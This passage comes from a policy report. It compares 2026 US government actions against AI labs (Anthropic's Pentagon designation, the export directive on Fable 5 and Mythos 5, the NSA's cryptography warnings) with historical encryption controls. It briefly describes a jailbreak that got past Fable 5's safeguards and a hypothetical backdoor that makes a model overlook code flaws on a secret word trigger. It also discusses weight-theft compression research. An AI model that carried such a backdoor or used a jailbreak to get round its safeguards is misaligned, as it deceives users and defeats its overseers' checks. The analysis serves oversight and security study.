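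Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deliberate and deceptive acts, while Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions in a contract. She wrote that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, under the majority's reading, to "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow, so almost any supplier that enforces a limit on use could qualify. CCIA is a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson reached much the same conclusion.

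The courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, but their readings of the statutes do not conflict. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. Both motives appear in Michael's memorandum. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, so the Pentagon might have acted even if Anthropic had refused quietly. But the official posts complained of the company's "arrogance" and politics, and Lin's explanation better fits the timing, since nobody in the government had documented a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

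### Where the case stands

Lin had suspended the 2010-law designation and the president's instruction on 26 March, and her August ruling made the suspension permanent. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal. The 2018-law designation has stayed in force because the Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend it during a military conflict. It bars Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work on them, but those contractors can use Claude for other work.

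Administration officials have not been consistent in their public statements about the designation. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Michael publicly reaffirmed the designation in early September, after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed to conflict with it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request. Morse noted that the full court had reversed panel rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.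 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's order was unrelated to the two limits on use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known time the United States has used export controls against a particular AI model for national security reasons.

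Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limited its use for certain hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It had given Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees.

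American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so sharing it with a German engineer in California is treated much like sending it to one in Munich. But an AI company usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, not their nationality. Many people also use a model through another company's product. If a software firm in Ohio builds Fable 5 into a program for hospitals, Anthropic receives requests from the firm's account and cannot tell whether an American or a Canadian nurse sent them. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed every such firm to collect reliable information about its users' nationality and pass it on. Anthropic instead disabled both models for all customers and kept older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, available.

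According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A user who got past Fable 5's safeguards might have had something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. An American official confirmed that Commerce had issued the directive, but this did not establish how serious the bypass was.

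The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after 18 days.

### A hosted model and a copied program

The export rules of the 1990s could not recall PGP once it was on the internet, because anyone who had downloaded it could run it and share it. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, never receive the model. Its weights stay on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, which process customers' requests and send back only the answers. If Anthropic stops responding to those requests, customers can no longer use the model.

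This makes a hosted model much easier to control. The government needs to give an order to only one company, the order can take effect the same day, and officials can reverse it just as quickly. A company can also keep records of who used the model and close a single account, which was impossible with a program on millions of computers.

The same convenience makes a mistake more harmful. The old rules mostly affected what people could buy next, and an American who already had strong encryption could keep using it. The June directive led to the removal of a model that businesses had already built into their products, and they had no time to find a replacement. Like the 40-bit limit, the directive was written for foreigners but also reduced what Americans could use, though this time they temporarily lost the whole product.

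This control ends if someone steals the weights, and a rule on Fable 5 does not affect a rival model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

### The NSA as a customer

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would provide Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. Lin's ruling cites news reports from around mid-April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. The White House budget office was also drawing up rules for other agencies to use it.

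Lin's order of 26 March had by then suspended the president's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products, but the designation under the 2018 law still applied to the Pentagon. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had given its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The NSA was adopting a new Anthropic model while its parent department was supposed to be removing the old ones. The agency may have had an exemption, or may have decided that it needed the best hacking model available. Either way, the reports are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because few networks would attract a saboteur more than the NSA's.

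In June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Only parts of the agency may have been affected because an office with its own copy of a model can keep running it when the developer shuts down its service, while an office that depends on the service cannot. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had warned in March that Anthropic might cut off the military's AI at a critical moment, but the NSA offices lost access after the White House imposed limits.

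The record gives different bodies quite different roles:

| Body | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| President and White House | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic in February, discussed working with it on Mythos in April, and reportedly imposed limits in June |
| Pentagon leadership | Demanded "all lawful uses", designated the company under two laws and ordered its products removed |
| Commerce Department | Issued the export directive |
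| NSA | Reportedly began using Mythos in April, and partly lost Mythos 5 in June |

There is no public evidence that the NSA asked for either measure. For the 2010-law designation, Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, so that someone who knows what foreign spies and saboteurs are doing judges the danger. The assessment came instead from Michael, whose job is research and engineering, and who was a party to the dispute because he was negotiating the contract at the same time. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had moved such assessments to his office. Lin ruled that this broke the regulations, since nobody had changed them.

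### Did the measures serve their purpose?

The Pentagon said it wanted to protect military systems from a supplier that might interfere with them. It could have achieved much of this by ending its own contracts, and neither court questioned its right to do so. The designation also covered contractors, who might otherwise have kept Claude inside equipment they built for the military. Katsas accepted that cutting Anthropic off entirely was quicker than examining every such use. That was an advantage for a department that distrusted Anthropic, but the Pentagon's continued negotiations and the NSA's adoption of Mythos suggest that the distrust was limited.

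The designation affected other suppliers more than Anthropic, by making it riskier for them to refuse. Anthropic kept its two limits, so by the test of a changed decision it was not captured. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had since risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her order, which had suspended most of the measures after less than a month.

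The export directive had a more plausible link to security. A working bypass could have given anyone with a Fable 5 account something close to Mythos 5's hacking ability. If the government had evidence of such a bypass, a short suspension was a sensible precaution, and 18 days might have been enough to repair a narrow fault.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address the jailbreak, however. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and the spy could have used an American's account. Anthropic closed those routes only by switching the models off for everyone, which the directive did not require. The suspension also took the models away from people who were using them to find and fix flaws. The jailbreak does little to explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, since that model's users already had a version with some safeguards removed.

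Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify everywhere their systems depend on an advanced AI model from any developer, record which foreign nationals can access it, and prepare for similar orders against other models. Foreign customers have the most reason to follow this advice, because a US government order can end their access to an American model the same day.

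## The encryption weaknesses found by AI models in 2026

Anthropic was warning the government about encryption at the same time as it was fighting the Pentagon in court. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because of these discoveries. It had reportedly also asked the labs to pause this line of research. Neither the labs nor the government has named the weak algorithms, so most people have to take the NSA's advice on trust. Some cryptographers distrust the agency because of what it did to earlier standards.

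### From rumour to warning

Rumours preceded the findings. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) traces many of them to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Aaronson's prediction turned out to be right, but some readers seem to have mistaken it for inside knowledge.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
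| Summer | The labs and the Trump administration begin private talks about the models' progress |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, reportedly halt AI research on cryptography |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes unrelated papers on lattice cryptography; The Information reports a pause at OpenAI |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its advice, and eight technology companies support it |
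| 3 December | The *Financial Times* traces the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic; *The New York Times* reports that the NSA was behind the pauses |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish a joint statement |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters report more about the NSA's requests |

The government's first announcement was both alarming and reassuring. The NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In its own release that day, the NSA described a "significant threat" to encryption (reported in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026).

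Both descriptions can be true, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method becomes available. The NSA believes that foreign adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose. Suppose an embassy needs three years to replace its encryption, and its messages stay sensitive for ten years. The last message it sends under the old encryption will be sensitive until 13 years from now, so the embassy has a problem if anyone learns to break that encryption before then.

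The advice was for the owners and suppliers of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks. It lists six steps, starting with an inventory of the encryption an organisation uses, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Operators should also remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that many websites use.

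The NSA had already announced post-quantum measures two months earlier under a separate executive order, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the next stage of its rules starts on 1 January 2027. From that date, new purchases for national security systems must support quantum-resistant encryption, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports a practical reason to hurry: some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. For example, a radio with its encryption built into a chip cannot be updated the way a browser can.

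Late that night Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who wrote that he had been briefed and could not share all the details. He advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" needs replacing. This advice is sensible for planning, since a large quantum computer would break both, but readers cannot tell from it which algorithms the models had weakened.

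The announcement also affected people who have no secrets to protect. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to authorise payments, so someone who could forge them could spend other people's coins. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Google and Mozilla also sped up their moves to newer encryption.

### What the labs disclosed

Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. It answers some of the obvious questions.

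| Question | Answer in the joint statement |
| --- | --- |
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What kind of weaknesses are they? | Flaws in the underlying mathematics, which "have always existed" |
| Which algorithms have them? | Not given |
| How much easier do they make an attack? | Not given, but there is no immediate threat to the public |
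| How and exactly when did the labs find them? | Withheld |
| Which methods do they not affect? | NIST's post-quantum standards |

A mathematical flaw is harder to fix than a software bug. When the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue, one company could write a fix for everyone. If an algorithm is weak, every product that uses it may have to change, and both ends of each connection have to support the replacement.

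Replacements already exist in three standards that NIST published in 2024. They are ML-KEM, a key-exchange method formerly called Kyber, and two signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The companies say these standards rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses.

Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The new schedule is better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than anything else they wrote, because they know the details and the change is expensive. Few other organisations will be able to move as fast.

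An official outside the labs has also confirmed the discovery. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NSA had briefed the centre, which is GCHQ's defensive arm. No academic cryptographer has been able to check the work in public.

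VandeHei gave a more worrying account the next day. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The labs have not repeated this in public. His account doesn't contradict their statement, since an attack that needs enormous computing power is no immediate threat to the public, but it would explain the agency's haste.

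### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic's papers of 30 November caused some confusion because they dealt with the mathematics behind the new standards rather than the old ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are lattice-based, so breaking them amounts to finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. This problem can also be written as a set of equations with small errors.

Take two secret numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17. Then 2x + 7y is 7 and 4x + 3y is 10. The owner of the secret adds an error of 1 to the first result and subtracts 1 from the second, and publishes this:

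- 2x + 7y = 8
- 4x + 3y = 9

Solving these equations in the usual way gives x = 1 and y = 13, which is far from the secret. An attacker can still find the secret by trying every possibility, because there are only two unknowns. But the version of ML-KEM that browsers use has 768 unknowns, and nobody has published a feasible way to find them.

To save space and time, ML-KEM generates each block of 256 equations from one list of 256 numbers, by shifting the list and changing some signs, instead of choosing all the multipliers (2, 7, 4 and 3 in the example) independently. Mathematicians call the result a structured lattice. The structure keeps the public key to 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured design in the same security category, but the structure might also help an attacker.

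Anthropic's papers proposed a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, reviewed the findings and wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. The papers did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods and did not weaken unstructured lattices.

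### The request to pause

According to VandeHei, the labs' progress "spooked the NSA", and the administration asked them to pause this work. He could not establish whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

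Nobody has officially confirmed or denied this. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. The request is fairly well supported, since *The New York Times* had also reported it. It is less clear how completely the labs complied. The companies wrote in the joint statement that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so some of that testing has probably continued. Anthropic also published its lattice papers during the reported pause, although it may have finished them earlier.

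VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or say who had told him. The June measures against GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models may account for some of them. If there were others, a White House official's statement in July that companies needed no permission to release a model was true in law but not in practice. VandeHei approves of how the government handled the encryption problem, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

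The NSA may want permanent rules. According to the Reuters sources, it has shown AI companies proposals under which:

- people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work
- the companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result

Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic are already carrying out part of the second proposal by strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

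A rule giving the NSA the first look at such weaknesses would make its dual mission central again, because the agency could choose each time between warning the public and eavesdropping. In this case it warned the public, and sooner than the companies expected, but it might not do so again.

### Secrecy, theft and Goldwasser's objection

The labs have strong reasons to keep the methods secret for now. If they published them, a foreign intelligence service with enough computers could start trying to decrypt the messages it has already recorded, while most organisations were still making their inventories. The labs also couldn't recall a published method if it turned out to be more powerful than they thought.

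The NSA also has to consider theft. Intelligence officials explained the administration's position partly by saying they feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make its own progress. The labs are responsible for their own security and have restricted access to the findings. A pause protects against theft in a way that access restrictions cannot, because it leaves no new results to steal.

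Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and she welcomes closer coordination between the labs, security agencies and cryptographers. But she distinguishes this caution from slowing the research itself. People trust encryption because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and in her view nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. If American labs stop, their adversaries can continue, and defenders will learn about the next weakness later than they could have.

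She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products that compute on encrypted data, a technique that generally depends on lattices. That is a reason for some caution about her reassurance on Anthropic's papers, but it has little bearing on her argument about research. OpenAI and Anthropic cited that argument with approval in their joint statement, which would be odd if they had willingly stopped their own work.

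The disagreement depends mostly on how far ahead the American labs are. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. These figures are rough, and a lab's lead in general ability may not match its lead in codebreaking. But if they are even approximately right, a pause would be too short for a hospital or a power company to replace its encryption. It could still prevent the theft of a new attack, but the labs would not find out whether the weaknesses they have already reported are worse than they look, which defenders need to know. Withholding the methods therefore seems easier to justify than stopping the research.

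Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more comfortable with government control. He said in a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

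Clearances would also cause trouble inside the labs, which employ many foreign experts. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the most important research to Americans. According to one of the Reuters sources, some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if the government classified it. Such a restriction would go well beyond the voluntary review of papers that academics accepted in 1981.

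### Bernstein's suspicions about the new standards

Everyone who issued a warning in December recommended switching to NIST's post-quantum standards. The labs found that these standards do not share the newly discovered weaknesses, but that does not rule out other weaknesses. Daniel Bernstein has argued since before the standards were finished that the NSA may have steered NIST towards something the agency can break.

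His suspicion begins with the NSA's motive. In his 2022 post on the cr.yp.to blog, he noted that the agency had an $80-million-a-year research programme whose aims included a quantum computer for breaking encryption, and a separate budget of more than $250 million a year for influencing commercial products. An agency preparing to break existing encryption would have an obvious interest in how strong the replacement is.

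Bernstein also gives examples of official reassurances that misled people. In 1997 William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, stressed to Congress that 78,000 ordinary computers had needed 96 days to break one DES message. A year later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's special-purpose machine broke DES far faster. The NSA's 1991 signature algorithm originally used 512-bit keys, which were too short even by the standards of the time, and NIST allowed longer ones only after a public outcry.

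NIST's open competition makes a hidden flaw harder to plant, but Bernstein thinks NIST's analysis also went wrong. In 2023 he accused it of exaggerating the strength of Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber, by multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added. Suppose each step of an attack takes 1,000 operations for calculation and the equivalent of a million for fetching data from memory. The step then takes the equivalent of 1,001,000 operations. Multiplying the two figures would give a billion, making the attack seem to require about a thousand times as much work as it does.

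Dustin Moody, who led NIST's post-quantum project, replied in *New Scientist* that NIST disagreed with this analysis and that informed people could differ on a question with no scientific certainty. NIST has also maintained that it made its own choices, whatever advice it took from the NSA. Bernstein has a stake in the dispute, since his own lattice design lost to Kyber. The dispute matters less in practice because browsers mostly use the larger Kyber-768, and the NSA requires the largest version, with 1,024 unknowns, for national security systems.

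Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, told Bloomberg in 2022 that the new standards had "no backdoors". A denial from the NSA is weak evidence after DES and Dual EC, but the agency's decision to protect American secrets with ML-KEM is stronger. European academics designed most of Kyber, the algorithm ML-KEM is based on, and many cryptographers with no ties to the NSA have studied it and consider it sound.

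### Should new encryption replace the old or join it?

The most practical disagreement is over whether to keep the old encryption alongside the new. In a hybrid connection, a browser and a server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine the two to make the key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The elliptic curve adds only 32 bytes to the 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key.

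Google and Cloudflare had already shown why this is useful. In 2019 they tested SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, on real web connections, combining it with an elliptic curve. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the curve still protected anything an eavesdropper had recorded during the test. Bernstein compares this protection to wearing a seat belt and wants every post-quantum connection to have it.

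The NSA does not require hybrids for national security systems and generally discourages them there. It is confident in the new algorithms and argues that running two methods complicates software, which leads to mistakes. It also argues that everyone would later have to make a second change to remove the old method. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also regards hybrids as a temporary measure. The German and French security agencies recommend them, and NIST permits but does not require them.

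In 2025 the dispute reached the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, when one of its working groups took up a proposal for web connections protected by ML-KEM alone. Bernstein objected formally and blamed the NSA's purchasing power for the demand. Supporters answered that some customers needed this option, that nobody else had to use it, and that hybrids would remain available. Both sides are probably right about the facts. The NSA's rules create a market for ML-KEM alone, but a company that sells to everyone can also offer hybrids.

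Hybrids are already common on the web. Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that they protected more than half of the human traffic it handled. Certificates and older equipment are further behind.

The discoveries of 2026 complicate this argument. If elliptic curves are among the weakened methods, the older method in a hybrid offers less protection than its supporters thought, which strengthens the NSA's case for dropping it. But the discoveries also show that a method can survive years of public scrutiny and still have a weakness that an AI model finds, and lattice encryption has had less scrutiny than RSA or elliptic curves. Outsiders can't weigh these points properly because only the NSA and the companies it briefed know which algorithms are weak and by how much.

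One option is to combine two new methods based on different mathematics. NIST has partly prepared for this. In March 2025 it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup in case someone finds a serious weakness in ML-KEM.

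## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI labs

American officials have dealt with AI labs in 2026 much as they once dealt with encryption companies, but AI models differ from ciphers in ways that change the likely results. The table compares all nine cases. The last column shows the number of years between the start of each arrangement and the first good public evidence of it, which sometimes came long after the first rumours.

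| Case | Means of influence | Open or secret | Security gained | Who gained influence | Trust lost | Years until the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DES | Advice to IBM | Known help, secret details | Strong tables, short key | NSA over IBM, in part | Long suspicion, but wide adoption | About 20 for the tables |
| Crypto AG | Ownership | Secret | Some, against weaker eavesdroppers | CIA and BND over the firm | Little until 2020, then the successors' business | 50 |
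| Export controls | Licences | Open rules, unexplained decisions | None for users | NSA over product design | Unknown | 0 |
| Clipper chip | Government purchases, easier exports | Open plan, secret cipher | Little, since few bought it | NSA over AT&T, briefly | Opposition from researchers and industry | 0 for the plan, 1 for the flaw |
| Dual EC | A standard, contracts | Secret | None | NSA over RSA and Juniper, reportedly | Heavy, for NIST as well as the NSA | 7 |
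| NSA as defender and wiretapper | Help, legal orders, cable taps, unreported flaws | Both | Real, from warnings and fixes | NSA over data more than products | Some foreign contracts, two EU data agreements | About 5 for PRISM and EternalBlue |
| Testing before release | Voluntary access, informal requests | Open order, secret tests | Unknown | Labs over the order, officials over GPT-5.6 | Too early to tell | 0 for the order; framework still secret |
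| Measures against Anthropic | Designation, export order | Open | Little shown | Government over other suppliers more than Anthropic | Worried business and foreign customers | 0 |
| Encryption weaknesses | Advice, reported request to pause | Public warning, secret findings | Faster replacement of old methods | NSA over the labs' research, reportedly | Too early to tell | Under 1; algorithms still unnamed |

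The table probably makes secrecy look less successful than it is, because it includes only secret arrangements that someone exposed. If an agency has been reading messages encrypted with a company's products for thirty years and nobody has noticed, that case is missing.

### Help that the NSA needed too

In these cases, openness affected whether people trusted the NSA's help more than whether the help worked. Intelligence agencies can improve security when they work in the open, as the NSA did when it reported the Windows flaw of 2020 and tested the candidates for AES. But the NSA's secret work on the DES tables also made that cipher stronger. Openness did not always earn trust, since foreign delegates distrusted Simon and Speck even though the NSA had published both ciphers.

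A better guide is whether the NSA's own side needed the product to be secure. American government offices ran Windows, and AES protects American secrets. With Clipper, the government wanted calls to be secure against everyone except itself, which made the NSA's design worse. The guide fails when only one party can use a weakness, as with Dual EC.

### Weaknesses that stayed in use

Dual EC is the clearest case of a secret weakness that helped an adversary and also damaged trust. Crypto AG fits less well. Other governments learned to read messages encrypted on its machines, but customers kept buying them for decades despite repeated accusations. DES is an exception. Its 56-bit key length was public, and only the NSA's reason for wanting such a short key was secret. DES became the world's most widely used cipher despite suspicion about it.

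Export-grade encryption was publicly known to be weak, yet it still endangered many secure websites fifteen years after the rules changed, so a weakness doesn't have to be secret to do harm. The weaknesses in these cases did damage because they stayed in use after attackers could exploit them, and secrecy made them last longer. Website operators removed most export-grade encryption within a year and a half of learning about the danger, while Juniper's customers used altered firewalls for three years because they had no way to notice the alteration.

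Labs replace their models much faster than banks replaced DES, so a weakness in one model may not last long. But programmers now use models to write software, and a flaw that a model puts into a hospital's software could remain long after the lab retires the model.

### Voluntary schemes and what stood behind them

Companies have usually kept voluntary arrangements when they stood to lose something by refusing. Boris Hagelin kept his unwritten promises to the Americans only while business was good, and the CIA later paid him a retainer. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. In *Locked Down*, an essay on growing state control of AI, Leicht adds that officials stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with selected defenders. He argues that the labs "never call the bluff" because they fear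 something worse. He also thinks the labs are increasingly alarmed by their own products, so fear of the government only partly explains why they comply.

A company under less pressure can leave a government project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) argues that the Pentagon learned from this not to rely on voluntary cooperation, and that the ultimatum to Anthropic was a result.

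With Clipper, the government had some leverage because it bought the devices and promised easier exports, but companies still expected to lose more than they gained. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, concludes that the decisive factor was industry's argument that key escrow would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad.

Two schemes lasted without much visible pressure. Contractors join the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because its services are free and useful. The voluntary review of cryptography papers lasted about ten years, although authors could ignore the result. They had little to lose by taking part, since the NSA rarely objected, and some may have remembered the secrecy orders of 1978. A lab has much more to lose by joining the reported pause in AI cryptography research, because its competitors keep working. The pause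 is therefore less likely to last unless the government applies some pressure.

Pressure does not guarantee compliance either. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use even after the Pentagon had carried out its threat.

### 512 numbers and 2.8 trillion

The eight DES tables contain 512 numbers. Outside researchers could study every one, and after Coppersmith published IBM's design rules, anyone could check that the tables followed them. The Kimi K3 model, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion learned numbers, and nobody knows a set of rules that would show what all of them do.

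Suppose someone trains a model to overlook a certain kind of flaw in code whenever the code contains a particular sequence of eight words. If each word comes from a list of 50,000, there are about 3.9 × 10³⁷ possible sequences, roughly a ninth of the number of 128-bit keys. Testers could not try them all. They might find the behaviour by luck or by studying the model's internal workings, but failing to find it would not show it was absent.

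Testers also lack good methods for judging more general dangers. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests.

Outsiders cannot fully check ciphers either. Cryptographers cannot prove that most ciphers are secure, and the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 had gone unnoticed through years of public study. Dual EC's point Q also looked the same whether or not its designer had kept a secret key. But Shumow and Ferguson showed, from the published standard alone, that a key to Dual EC must exist. An outsider with access to an AI model has no comparable way to find where a hidden behaviour might be.

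This favours giving expert testers much deeper access than the public has. It also increases the risk of letting one secretive agency do the testing, because outsiders cannot check its verdict. A lab that added a hidden behaviour to a model at an agency's request would be harder to catch than RSA was. There is no public evidence that any agency has made such a request.

### Stolen weights

A good cipher remains secure when everyone knows how it works, so only the keys have to be secret, whereas the developer of a closed model has to keep the model itself secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, but it found that security varied across the industry and might not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers had promised to protect their weights against organised criminals and dishonest employees,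 while others had made no public commitment.

State-backed thieves are harder to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The developer would start this work only once it saw evidence that its models had certain dangerous abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that protection against the most capable states could take many years. Some of the necessary work, such as securing buildings and the supply of hardware, is slow however much a company spends.

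A model's size gives it some protection from theft, because copying it out of a data centre takes time and may attract attention. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that compression weakens this protection. A thief does not need the compressed copy to run efficiently, so he can shrink it much further than a company normally would. The researchers achieved more than sixteenfold compression with little loss of quality, which could shorten a sixteen-day theft to less than a day. They also examined three defences: making weights harder to compress, changing them over time so that the thief has no fixed set to copy, and marking them so that investigators can identify a stolen copy, which helps only after the theft.

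The danger that model weights will be stolen is a reason for labs to accept help from an agency that knows how foreign spies work, but also a reason not to give that agency its own copies of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* recommends keeping weights in a few places, while the NSA wants access to all the models. The NSA could avoid this conflict by running its tests on the developer's computers, although the developer might then learn what it was testing for.

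### A handful of firms and a downloadable rival

In the 1990s a single programmer could write a new encryption product, but today only a few companies can build the most capable AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run these models. Leicht doubts that the encryption disputes of the 1990s are a good guide for AI. He argues that governments lost control of encryption because the technology was too elusive, whereas AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill.

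Others expect the older pattern to repeat. Freethink's *Governing AGI* uses the 40-bit limit as a warning about rules for AI. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the June directive was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. But Cody also reports that the government lifted the directive after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so it may have ended because officials got what they wanted.

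How much a control achieves depends on how good the alternatives are. In July the British and American testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser-engine flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its own choosing | 0 | 20 on average |
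| Average progress through a 32-step break-in | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off safeguards on the closed models, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get less from them than these figures suggest. Closed models were still well ahead of open ones, so restricting them could delay attackers. But Kimi K3 completed one break-in, and the gap is narrowing. The export controls of the 1990s also caused delays, and they worked best against people who could not build their own encryption.

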